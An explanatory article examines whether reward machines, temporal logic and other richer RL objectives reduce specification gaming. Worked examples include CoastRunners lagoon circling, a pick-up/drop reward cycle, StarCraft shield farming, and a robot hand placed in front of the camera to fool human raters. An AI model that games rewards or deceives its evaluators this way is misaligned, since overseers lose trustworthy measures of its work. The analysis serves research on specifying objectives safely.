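# Whether richer objective formalisms reduce specification gaming or create new loopholes

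## What richer objectives are and where a loophole can arise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many trials, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Designers choose the reward to express what they want, but the agent often collects a high total without doing the job. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

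Some researchers have proposed replacing the single reward number per step with an automaton that tracks progress through a task, a temporal logic formula, several separate rewards, or a function of how often the agent visits each situation. These objective formalisms can express goals that a plain reward cannot. Researchers disagree about whether the added expressiveness leaves fewer loopholes or only different ones.

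### Decision processes and a storeroom robot

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between two shelves, A and B, starting at A. At each stop, it puts a red or blue label on the shelf, covering the old one. The states are "at A" and "at B", the actions are "red" and "blue", and the choice of colour does not affect where the robot goes next. The designer wants the shelves to have different colours but does not mind which shelf gets which.

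A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy fixes one action per state, so the robot has four deterministic policies: red-blue, blue-red, red-red and blue-blue, with the colour for shelf A first. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions instead, as when the robot tosses a coin at every stop.

A Markov reward is a single number R(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, and the discounted return of a run is the sum of these discounted rewards. The score J(π) of a policy π is its expected discounted return.

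The last definition is the occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of times a policy makes each transition:

m(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent goes from s by action a to s′ at step t)

With γ = 0.9, the robot's discounted visits to shelf A, at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26. Its discounted visits to shelf B add up to 4.74. Under the red-blue policy, "red at A" therefore has an occupancy of 5.26, "blue at B" has 4.74, and the other two combinations have zero.

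Specification gaming involves two objectives. The designer trains the agent on a proxy objective and cares about a true objective. A loophole is a behaviour that the proxy accepts or prefers and the designer would reject. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that π′ scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. Gaming occurs when training finds such a π′. (For ordinary rewards, a theorem on "unhackable" proxies shows how hard it is to exclude every such pair.)

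### A task that no Markov reward can state

A more careful reward may close the loopholes that a careless one leaves, but more care does not help in the storeroom example. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) used a task with the same structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to show that Markov rewards cannot express some goals. They call the task XOR, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

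The proof needs one fact: the score of a policy is linear in its occupancy measure. The expected return is a sum over time steps of γᵗ times the probability of each transition times its reward. Grouping the terms by transition, instead of by time step, gives

J(π) = Σ m(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′)

so the score is a weighted sum of the occupancies, with the rewards as weights. For the robot, the next state follows from the current one, and four numbers describe each policy:

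| Policy | Red at A | Blue at A | Red at B | Blue at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-blue (good) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| blue-red (good) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| red-red (bad) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| blue-blue (bad) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The two good rows sum to 5.26, 5.26, 4.74, 4.74, and so do the two bad rows. Because the score is linear, J(red-blue) + J(blue-red) = J(red-red) + J(blue-blue) for every Markov reward. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no Markov reward can rank the policies that way.

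The equation means that a designer using this formalism cannot give both good arrangements the top score without also giving it to the bad ones. This creates a loophole in which a robot that labels everything red gets the top score.

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can still make any single deterministic policy the best one. The designer can choose red-blue and give one point for each red label at A and each blue label at B. Red-blue then scores 10. But red-red scores 5.26, blue-blue scores 4.74, and blue-red, which the designer would have been happy with, scores 0. Skalse and Abate argue that such misrankings matter because training in complex environments seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

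The result does not depend on the fixed rail, which only makes the proof shorter. Abel and colleagues show that it holds for the XOR task under every transition function and discount factor. They reason that an agent can always improve a suboptimal policy by changing its action in a single state. If a reward ranks a set of policies above all others, a chain of these single-state changes must therefore connect any two policies in the set without leaving it. No such chain connects red-blue and blue-red, because they differ at both shelves and every policy one change away from either is bad.

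Such tasks are not rare. In small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and computed how many of these sets a Markov reward could single out. The share was below 100% in nearly all settings, and it fell as the policies within a set became less alike. They also give a more familiar example of such a task, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

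*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) observes that the result concerns only rewards that are Markov in the state space the designer uses to describe the task. It also notes that another of the counterexamples requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The storeroom task does not have that weakness, since the robot visits both shelves endlessly, but the point about state spaces applies to it. If the state also recorded the colour of the last label, an ordinary reward could give a point for each change of colour, and this would remove the difficulty.

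### Four richer formalisms

A reward machine supplies that memory. It is a finite automaton that runs alongside the agent. Each transition in the environment may change the machine's state, and the machine's move determines which reward function applies at that step. The storeroom needs three machine states: "no label yet", "last label red" and "last label blue". The machine gives one point whenever the new colour differs from the last. With γ = 0.9, red-blue and blue-red both score 9, the coin-tossing robot scores 4.5, and red-red and blue-blue score 0.

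Linear temporal logic, or LTL, replaces points with a formula that is true or false of a whole run. Operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" connect basic facts across time. The storeroom task becomes "always: if red, then next blue; and if blue, then next red". A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true, so both good policies score 1 and both bad ones score 0. However, a run gets no partial credit. A robot that gets one label in a thousand wrong will almost surely make a mistake at some point in an endless run, so it scores 0, the same as a robot that labels everything red.

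With a vector reward the designer keeps several rewards apart and adds a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate give four examples:

- maximise the rewards in strict order of priority;
- maximise whichever reward is lowest;
- count how many rewards reach their thresholds;
- maximise one reward once another has reached a threshold.

They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a rule only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighting of the rewards, which none of these four does outside degenerate cases. (Whether one scalar reward could suffice for general intelligence is a separate quarrel, between Silver and colleagues and Vamplew and colleagues.)

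In the storeroom, thresholds on a vector reward can separate the good deterministic policies from the bad ones, but they leave a loophole for stochastic policies. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector reward, where a policy is acceptable if each of its rewards reaches a lower bound. In the storeroom, one reward could count red labels and another blue labels, with at least 4.7 of each required. Red-blue and blue-red pass with 5.26 and 4.74, while red-red and blue-blue fail with 10 and 0. But the coin-tossing robot also passes, with 5 of each, even though half of its labels match the one before. Changing the thresholds would not exclude it without also excluding a good policy, because its occupancy measure is exactly the average of the two good ones and so meets any lower bound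 that both of them meet.

A convex objective is a curved function of the occupancy measure, whereas ordinary expected reward is a linear one. In the storeroom, one such objective is the square of the difference between the discounted count of labels that fit red-blue and the discounted count of those that fit blue-red. The difference is 10 for one good policy and -10 for the other, so both score 100. The two bad policies score 0.28, and the coin-tosser scores 0.

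The curve also gives an odd score to a robot that tosses one coin at the start, picks red-blue or blue-red accordingly and then always keeps to it. The designer would be satisfied with this robot. But it has the same occupancy measure as the robot that tosses a coin at every stop, so it also scores 0, and the two would tie under any other function of the occupancy measure. The reward machine gives the robot that tosses only once the full 9.

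### What expressivity results establish

The expressivity of a formalism is the set of orderings over policies that it can state. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms in this respect. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, a count that includes each formalism paired with itself, they proved either that one can state every ordering the other can, in every environment, or that it cannot. No usable formalism came out on top. Five of the more practical ones can each state something that the other four cannot:

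| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Can it state the storeroom task? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards that depend on the machine's state | Yes |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the run makes a formula true | Yes |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | An arbitrary function of the ordinary expected return | Yes, by squaring a difference |
| Limit average reward | Long-run average reward per step | No |
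| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities in each state | No |

The two failures in the table have the same cause as before. On the fixed rail, both scores still add up shelf by shelf, so the good and bad policies again have equal totals. Each formalism also has distinctions it cannot express. A limit average is unaffected by differences that appear only early in a run. LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because a formula is either satisfied or not. Unlike LTL, a reward machine cannot make the score jump when the policy changes by an infinitesimal amount.

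Some formalisms in the comparison are more expressive than all five, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody could optimise them in general. One of these, an arbitrary function of several expected rewards, needs as many reward functions as there are transitions to reach its full power, which is ten million in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions. They did not assess the trade-off between expressivity and tractability, and considered only stationary policies, which choose actions by the current state alone. The example of the robot with the single coin suggests that the rankings change for agents with memory.

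A result of this kind shows that a suitable objective exists but doesn't guarantee that a designer will write it. Abel and colleagues offer an efficient procedure that returns a correct Markov reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise, but the designer has to supply the full transition function and a list of the acceptable policies. Even an environment with 20 states and four actions has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies to sort through. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments while no single reward is correct in all of them, so choosing a reward can require knowing the environment.

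A more expressive formalism can still express every faulty objective that the simpler one could, and it adds new faulty objectives as well as good ones. For example, a reward machine with one state is an ordinary Markov reward, so a designer can write any faulty Markov reward as a reward machine with the same loophole.

### Three places for a loophole

Loopholes differ in where they enter, and a repair in one place does nothing for a fault in another.

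A loophole can arise in the gap **between intent and the written objective**, when the designer writes something other than what they meant. Suppose the storeroom designer writes only half of the formula, "always: if red, then next blue". Red-blue and blue-red both satisfy it, but so does blue-blue, because it never uses red and so never triggers the condition. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The lower bounds that admitted the coin-tosser are the same kind of fault, and so is the Markov reward that gives all four policies the same score. Expressivity affects only this gap, and only the part of it that comes from the limits of the language.

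A loophole can arise when labels don't match the world. A formula about "red" and "blue" needs a labelling function, which determines which of these facts hold at a given moment. In a real storeroom, that might be a camera and a classifier. A robot that holds a blue card in front of the lens satisfies the formula as the computer evaluates it, whatever is on the shelf. Subramani and colleagues take the transitions themselves as the basic facts of their logic, so labels cannot be wrong in their theory, and the theory does not address this loophole.

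Ordinary rewards depend on sensors too, but a sensor error can last longer in a reward machine. If a sensor misfires once under a Markov reward, the reward is wrong for one step. A reward machine that has registered "parcel delivered" by mistake moves on to the next stage of the task and gives rewards by that stage's rules until something moves it back.

**Between the written objective and the signal used in training.** Most learning algorithms need rewards, so a formula must first be turned into rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual method, in which an engineer converts the LTL formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment into a larger decision process, and then constructs a reward function that determines when, where and how much reward the agent receives. Shao finds that existing methods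 with guarantees don't make clear how to choose the settings those guarantees depend on, and that they need a lot of data.

A logical formula can't always be translated exactly into a reward. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on training agents from logical formulas, reports a theorem that applies when the transition probabilities are unknown. For some formulas about endless runs, no discounted reward, at any discount factor, is guaranteed to have the same best policy as the formula. Discounting makes it matter when the agent succeeds, even if the formula only requires it to succeed eventually.

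Helper rewards, added to make training easier, can widen the gap. The storeroom formula gives 0 to every robot that ever slips, which gives a beginner no guidance, so an engineer may add a helper reward. A point for each change of colour would do no harm. But if early versions of the robot used too little blue, the engineer might give a point for each blue label, which would teach the robot to follow one blue label with another. Nobody could find this fault by reading the formula, because the formula would still be correct.

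### The two positions

Advocates of logical specifications, such as Jothimurugan and colleagues, argue that reward engineering "conflates two distinct problems": specifying what the agent should accomplish, and choosing rewards that will help it learn, which is known as reward shaping. The distinction predates their tutorial. Abel and colleagues credit Jonathan Sorg with the observation that a reward both defines a task and lays out the "bread crumbs" that lead an agent to it. When the same rewards serve both purposes, an agent can keep collecting the ones meant to guide it without completing the task.

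The remedy is for the designer to write a specification and for an algorithm to do the reward shaping. For a warehouse robot, the tutorial gives the specification "eventually g and always not o", where g is the target location and o is an obstacle. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) had already built such a system in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, with a language for tasks and a compiler that turns a specification into a reward. Alur, Bansal and colleagues have since presented the approach and its theoretical limits in *Communications of the ACM*. Ambadkar's doctoral project, also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the approach as a "principled alternative" to hand-made rewards and the hacking they can lead to.

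The case has strengths because a formula has an exact meaning, it reads somewhat like a sentence, and designers can build long formulas from short ones. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the separation is exact in principle, because Jothimurugan and colleagues show that a reward of 1 at the end of a successful run, and 0 otherwise, has the same best policy as the specification.

The opposing position is that richer objectives have more parts that can go wrong. A Markov reward is one function. A reward machine adds states, transitions between them and a labelling function; a vector reward adds thresholds or priorities; an LTL goal adds a translation into rewards. People write each of these parts, an error in any of them can become a loophole, and a strong optimiser will search all of them. A designer who trusts the formula may not check the other parts. Ambadkar, who favours specifications,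 concedes that the formulas in use are often coarse or under-specified. Subramani and colleagues found a version of the problem in their own definitions, some of which give results that no computer could achieve because they assume numbers of unlimited precision. They considered tightening the definitions and remarked that "virtually any formal definition of an informal concept can be 'gamed'".

Defenders of logic can reply that Markov rewards involve the same parts. A designer who writes a Markov reward for a task with several stages still has to decide what counts as a finished stage, and hides that decision in the reward values, where a reviewer will have more trouble finding it. This defense depends largely on whether people can read a formula and see what it permits, which has to be tested by experiment.

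The theorems settle only part of this dispute. They support the advocates of richer objectives in cases like the storeroom, where no Markov reward can favour both good arrangements without creating a loophole. But a more careful Markov reward would have closed many familiar loopholes. Theorems about expressivity can't show whether richer objectives would reduce those, so the evidence has to come from trained agents.

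## A boat race scored by a reward machine

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best-known cases of an agent gaming its reward. The researchers were training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people think the goal is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced and used it as the reward.

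The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. Circling was the better policy under that reward, so the learning algorithm had not failed.

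*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that designers can't judge a reward function without also looking at the environment. Points for items along a path encourage an agent to follow the path, unless the items reappear. The same reward might have produced an agent that raced normally if the course had no lagoon.

OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. All three derive the objective from people or other games instead of a designer's formula. A reward machine keeps the hand-written objective but makes each reward depend on what the boat has already done.

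### How a reward machine works

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the formal definition. The designer first chooses a set of basic facts, such as "the boat is passing gate 1". The machine then has four parts:

- a finite set of states U, some of which may be terminal, meaning that the task ends there;
- a start state u₀;
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current one, u, and the set σ of facts that hold at this step;
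- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the payment for the step.

This is the simple form of a reward machine. In the general form, each machine state selects a whole Markov reward function, so the reward can also depend on details of the environment, such as how hard a robot drives its joints.

When the agent takes action a and the environment moves from s to s′, the labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns σ, and the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, σ).

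Standard algorithms can't handle a reward that depends on history, so the engineer combines the environment and the reward machine. Each pair (s, u) becomes a single state of a larger decision process. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if u′ is the machine state that δᵤ gives, and zero otherwise. In this larger process the reward depends only on the current transition, so it is Markov again. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table that estimates the return from each action in each state. Here it needs one row for each pair (s, u), so 1,000 boat positions and four machine states make 4,000 rows.

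Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines mainly to speed up learning, not to prevent gaming. After each step, their algorithm also computes the reward the machine would have given in each of its other states, and learns from those hypothetical cases. Engineers can write a machine by hand or have a program translate a temporal-logic formula into one.

### Gates in order

An illustrative machine for the boat race pays only when the boat passes three gates and the finish line in order:

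| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate passed | Gate 1 | Gate 1 passed | 1 |
| Gate 1 passed | Gate 2 | Gate 2 passed | 1 |
| Gate 2 passed | Gate 3 | Gate 3 passed | 1 |
| Gate 3 passed | Finish line | Race over | 10 |

In all other cases the machine stays where it is and pays nothing.

Suppose the lagoon lies between gates 1 and 2. When the boat passes gate 1, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to the state "gate 1 passed". The boat then enters the lagoon and hits a target. Targets are not among the machine's basic facts, so the labelling function returns an empty set, no row of the table applies, and the reward is 0. The same happens at the other two targets and on every later lap. Circling back through gate 1 would also give no reward, because only gate 2 now triggers one.

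With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps between gates, a boat that finishes the race earns 0.82 + 0.67 + 0.55 + 4.48, or about 6.5, while a boat that stays in the lagoon earns 0.82. Every row of the table moves the machine to a later state, so it can give each reward only once, whatever the layout of the course.

An ordinary Markov reward given only at the finish line would also have made circling worthless. But the boat would then have no guidance until it first finished by accident. Rewards at the gates give guidance, but if they depend only on the boat's position, the boat can collect them repeatedly by circling through a gate. Because the reward machine has memory, it can give rewards at the gates without letting the boat collect them repeatedly.

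The machine still omits a lot, including fires and collisions, so a boat that rams its way through the field gets as much reward as one that races cleanly, and more if ramming saves time. A designer could add a rule like the one in an example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, where a robot carries coffee through an office and the episode ends without reward if it breaks a decoration. Tolerating five collisions and ending the race at the sixth requires a larger machine, because it has to track the number of collisions as well as the last gate, which takes 24 non-terminal states instead of four.

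*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different repair for CoastRunners. ("Omega-regular" describes conditions on endless runs that a finite automaton can check.) It keeps the points for targets but adds a higher-priority requirement that the boat eventually finish. This looks weaker than the gates, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A boat could satisfy the requirement by circling a thousand times and then finishing, and still earn nearly as much as it would by circling forever.

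Hahn and colleagues make a stronger case with a patrol robot. Their reward machine gives a reward each time the robot completes a round of four rooms, but a loose electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a longer route or try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of being permanently disabled. If the discount factor is close to 1, the return is roughly proportional to the number of rounds the robot completes in a given time. The repair is then worth the risk whenever the safe round takes more than about 1.25 times as long as the short one. In that case, the best policy risks disabling the robot even though the machine rewards exactly the task the designer had in mind. When Hahn and colleagues trained an agent on an objective that gave priority to the probability of patrolling forever, it avoided the wire.

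### A cycle that pays

The race machine only moves forward, but many tasks need a machine that can go back. A delivery robot that drops its parcel, for instance, has to pick it up again. Suppose a delivery machine pays 1 when the robot picks up a parcel and 5 when it delivers the parcel ten steps later, which ends the task. If the robot drops the parcel, the machine returns to its start state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two obvious policies earn:

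- deliver the parcel: 1 + 5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 3.99
- pick it up and drop it every two steps, for ever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26

The robot that never delivers anything earns more than two and a half times as much reward as one that does. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and the fault appears only when someone traces a full loop from the machine's start state back to it.

A bigger prize for delivery would help, but the minimum size depends on the building. The prize has to exceed about 15.5 at a distance of ten steps and about 25.8 at twenty.

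Cycles that give repeated reward also occur in practice. Dharna and colleagues report one from StarCraft II battles in which the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The agents learned to spare units whose shields grow back, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The reward was an ordinary one, and the cycle was in the game, as it was in CoastRunners.

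The cycle is easier to find when it is in a reward machine. An engineer can list the loops in a three-state diagram and add up the rewards around each, whereas finding the lagoon required knowing the map. But a loop with a positive total isn't always a mistake. A reward machine for a patrol task should reward every round, so a person still has to decide which loops are intended.

### Repair by potential-based shaping

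The payment for picking up the parcel was only meant to guide the robot towards delivery. Potential-based shaping is a way to give such guidance without changing which policies are best. Ng and colleagues proved the result in 1999, and Toro Icarte and colleagues apply it to reward machines. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), its potential, and adds a supplement to the reward at every step:

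γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When these supplements are discounted and summed over a run, almost all the terms cancel, because step t adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(uₜ₊₁) and step t + 1 subtracts it. If terminal states have potential zero, only −Φ(u₀) remains, which is the same for every policy. The supplements therefore shift all scores by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

To repair the delivery machine, the designer first removes the payment of 1, so that the objective is simply 5 for a delivery. The designer then sets the potential of "carrying" to 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and the other potentials to zero. The supplements are:

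| Move | Supplement |
|---|---|
| Pick up the parcel | +1 |
| Carry it for one step | −0.053 |
| Drop it | −1.053 |
| Deliver it | −1.053, on top of the payment of 5 |

The robot still gets 1 for a pick-up. But dropping the parcel one step later incurs a penalty of 1.053 × 0.95 = 1 after discounting, so the cycle earns zero. Delivering earns 2.99, the same as without supplements.

The order of these steps matters because shaping preserves the ranking of policies, even a bad one. If the designer had kept the original reward of 1 and added supplements, cycling would still be the best policy.

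DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling because it was not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, endless circling would have earned no more in total than standing still.

Even correct shaping can give odd rewards along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically for the coffee robot, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every terminal state must have the same potential, whether the task ended well or badly, so the robot gets 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. Breaking decorations still isn't the best policy, because doing nothing forever also gives a total reward of 0.9 and delivering the coffee earns more than either. But the guarantee covers only the final ranking of policies, not how quickly or safely an agent learns. In their experiments, shaping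 helped Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in tasks with continuous states.

Other helper rewards lack this guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested one method that trains a separate sub-policy for each transition in the reward machine and gives it a bonus for making that transition. They tried it on a simulated cheetah-like robot whose task was to run back and forth between two points. The robot ran at full speed up to each point, overshot it and lost time turning round. It completed about six laps per episode, while an agent trained without the bonus learned to brake early and completed nine. Both agents had the same reward machine, so the difference came from the training signal.

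### When the labels are wrong

So far the labelling function has made no mistakes, but a single false report of gate 2 would let the boat skip that gate for good.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that can't observe the true labels. The agent has only a fallible detector, such as a sensor or a neural network, and has to estimate which state the machine is in. The true labels still determine its reward, which it receives during training but not afterwards. Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the estimate:

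- Naive: accept the detector's most likely answer and move the machine accordingly.
- Independent Belief Updating: keep a probability for each machine state and update it at every step, as if each new reading were independent of the earlier ones.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling: estimate the machine state from the whole history, allowing for the fact that repeated readings of the same thing tend to share the same error.

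In the simplest task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite, a worthless lookalike. Its detector gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 chance of being gold. The Naive robot typically dug there, counted the gold as found and went straight to the depot.

Independent updating avoids that kind of premature certainty but makes a different error, which led the robot to dig in the same places repeatedly. If a cell has a 0.3 chance of holding gold, the estimated chance of having found some rises to 0.51 after two digs there and 0.97 after ten. The true chance stays at 0.3, because the cell either holds gold or doesn't.

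| Task | Naive | Independent Belief Updating | Temporal Dependency Modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver gold | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure the kitchen chores are done, then leave | Does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

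In the traffic task, the car's only camera faces forward, so the car can't detect the colour of the light when reversing. The chance of red was usually below one half, and the Naive method rounded it down to "no violation". The same rounding happened to help in the kitchen task, where each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The method rounded this down to "not done", so the robot went in and did the work. Independent updating counted the one-in-three chance again at every step, so if the robot waited outside long enough, the estimated probability that the kitchen was clean rose to almost one.

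In a fourth task, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, all three methods learned an effective policy. If the car was unsure whether it had reached a pillar, it could drive closer to check. Temporal Dependency Modelling performed well in all four tasks, close to an agent with access to the true labels. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them, so the machine helped even with unreliable labels. But Temporal Dependency Modelling needs an estimator built for the particular machine. In the three larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained the estimator on histories marked with the true machine states, and they warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from.

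The robot that dug up pyrite was wrong about its own progress but received no reward for the mistake, so these failures are not quite specification gaming. Outside a simulator, though, a designer may have only the detector to calculate rewards from, and then the agent is rewarded for false detections.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which an agent fooled its detector, a group of people who watched video clips and judged how well a robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which corrected the labels without changing the goal.

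*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) has the agent learn the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. One example shows how often an accurate sensor can give false alarms. A coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present, but only two of the 108 cells in the office contain a coffee machine. Over one visit to every cell, the detector would give about two correct alarms and one false one. The chance that coffee is present when it goes off is therefore only about 65%.

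Parac and colleagues' system, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state and applies potential-based shaping to those probabilities. They report that it performs about as well as systems with hand-written machines, and better than recurrent neural networks that have to learn the history themselves.

However, Prob-IRM updates its probabilities by the same independent rule that misled the kitchen robot. If one spot in the office always triggered a false detection, a second visit would raise the estimated chance that the agent has coffee from 65% to 88%. The training reward also depends on these estimates, so the agent could earn shaping rewards for coffee it doesn't have. One safeguard is the assumption that the agent always learns for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. That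 would require someone to check the outcome without relying on the sensors.

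## Temporal-logic goals turned into rewards

If a program derives the rewards from a temporal-logic formula, the designer no longer has to decide how much reward to give for picking up a parcel. But the program's author still needs a rule for assigning rewards that works for every formula in every environment. The first such rule left loopholes even when the formula stated the task exactly, and later proofs established limits on what any such rule can achieve.

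### Formulas about endless runs

LTL formulas combine basic facts with "not", "and" and "or", and use four operators to connect one step of an endless run to another:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | X green |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | (not obstacle) U goal |
| F q (eventually) | q holds now or at some later step | F goal |
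| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G not obstacle |

The last two are abbreviations: F q is short for "true U q", and G p for "not F not p".

The order of nested operators matters. GF charger ("always eventually") requires a robot to visit the charger infinitely often, while FG charger ("eventually always") requires it to go there at some point and never leave. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The formula is (not p) U (p and X G not p), where p means "at the petrol station". It requires the car to stay away until the step when it visits, and never to be there from the next step on.

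No finite part of a run can show whether the run satisfies a formula like GF charger. A robot may still satisfy the formula after a million steps without charging, or fail it after charging a thousand times. But a learning algorithm needs rewards at specific steps.

### From a formula to an automaton

Standard programs turn a formula into a finite automaton, which moves from state to state much like a reward machine. Because a run never ends, the automaton has no final state and accepts or rejects the run according to which of its transitions occur infinitely often.

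Under a Büchi condition, some transitions count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. An automaton for the formula "G not b and GF g" needs only two states, "safe" and "trap". A step with b moves the automaton from "safe" to "trap" permanently. A step with g but not b keeps it in "safe" and counts as accepting.

A deterministic automaton, which has exactly one possible move at each step, can't express every formula with a Büchi condition. The textbook example is FG g, which requires g to hold at every step from some point on. The automaton would have to recognise the last step without g, but nothing in the run marks it as the last. A Rabin condition solves this with a list of pairs, each containing a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, some good transition occurs infinitely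 often and the bad ones eventually stop. FG g needs only one pair, in which steps with g are good and steps without it are bad.

### Payments for good transitions

Sadigh and colleagues devised the first reward scheme of this kind in 2014. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues describe the scheme and show where it fails. The scheme combines the automaton with the environment, as with a reward machine, and defines a separate reward function for each Rabin pair. Each function gives a fixed positive reward for a good transition, a fixed negative reward for a bad one, and zero for any other.

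Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one of the pairs, a high enough discount factor and a large enough penalty ensure that every top-scoring policy also satisfies it with probability 1. Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim with two small grid worlds. When the discount factor is close to 1, the policies with the best discounted score also have the best average reward per step, so comparing averages is enough to check both examples.

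In one example, a robot starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. The labels g0 and g1 mark the two cells next to it, and b marks the forbidden cell diagonally opposite. The robot can rest, or it can "go", which moves it at random to one of the two adjacent cells. The formula is [(FG g0) or (FG g1)] and G not b, so the robot has to settle permanently in one of the marked cells and never enter the forbidden one. It can satisfy this by going once, which always takes it to a marked cell, and then resting there forever.

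The automaton has one Rabin pair for settling at g0 and another for settling at g1, and the scheme rewards only one of them at a time. Under the reward for g0, a robot resting at g1 does no better than one in the forbidden cell, so a robot that lands on g1 has nothing to lose by going again. Suppose both directions are equally likely. From g1 the robot returns to the start half the time and enters the forbidden cell the other half. Its chance V of ever settling at g0 is then

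V = ½ + ½ · ½ · V, so V = ⅔

The highest-scoring policy therefore enters the forbidden cell in one run out of three, even though another policy never enters it. The reward for g1 has the same fault, and no choice of bonus and penalty removes it. As in the storeroom example, the designer would accept either of two outcomes, but the reward function gives credit for only one.

The formula for the other grid world, "G not b and GF g", needs only the two-state Büchi automaton described above, not Rabin pairs. Each accepting transition earns a fixed reward. One opening move guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula. Another is a gamble that leads with probability p to a cell where the robot can make accepting transitions more often, and otherwise leads to failure. When p is above one half, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble.

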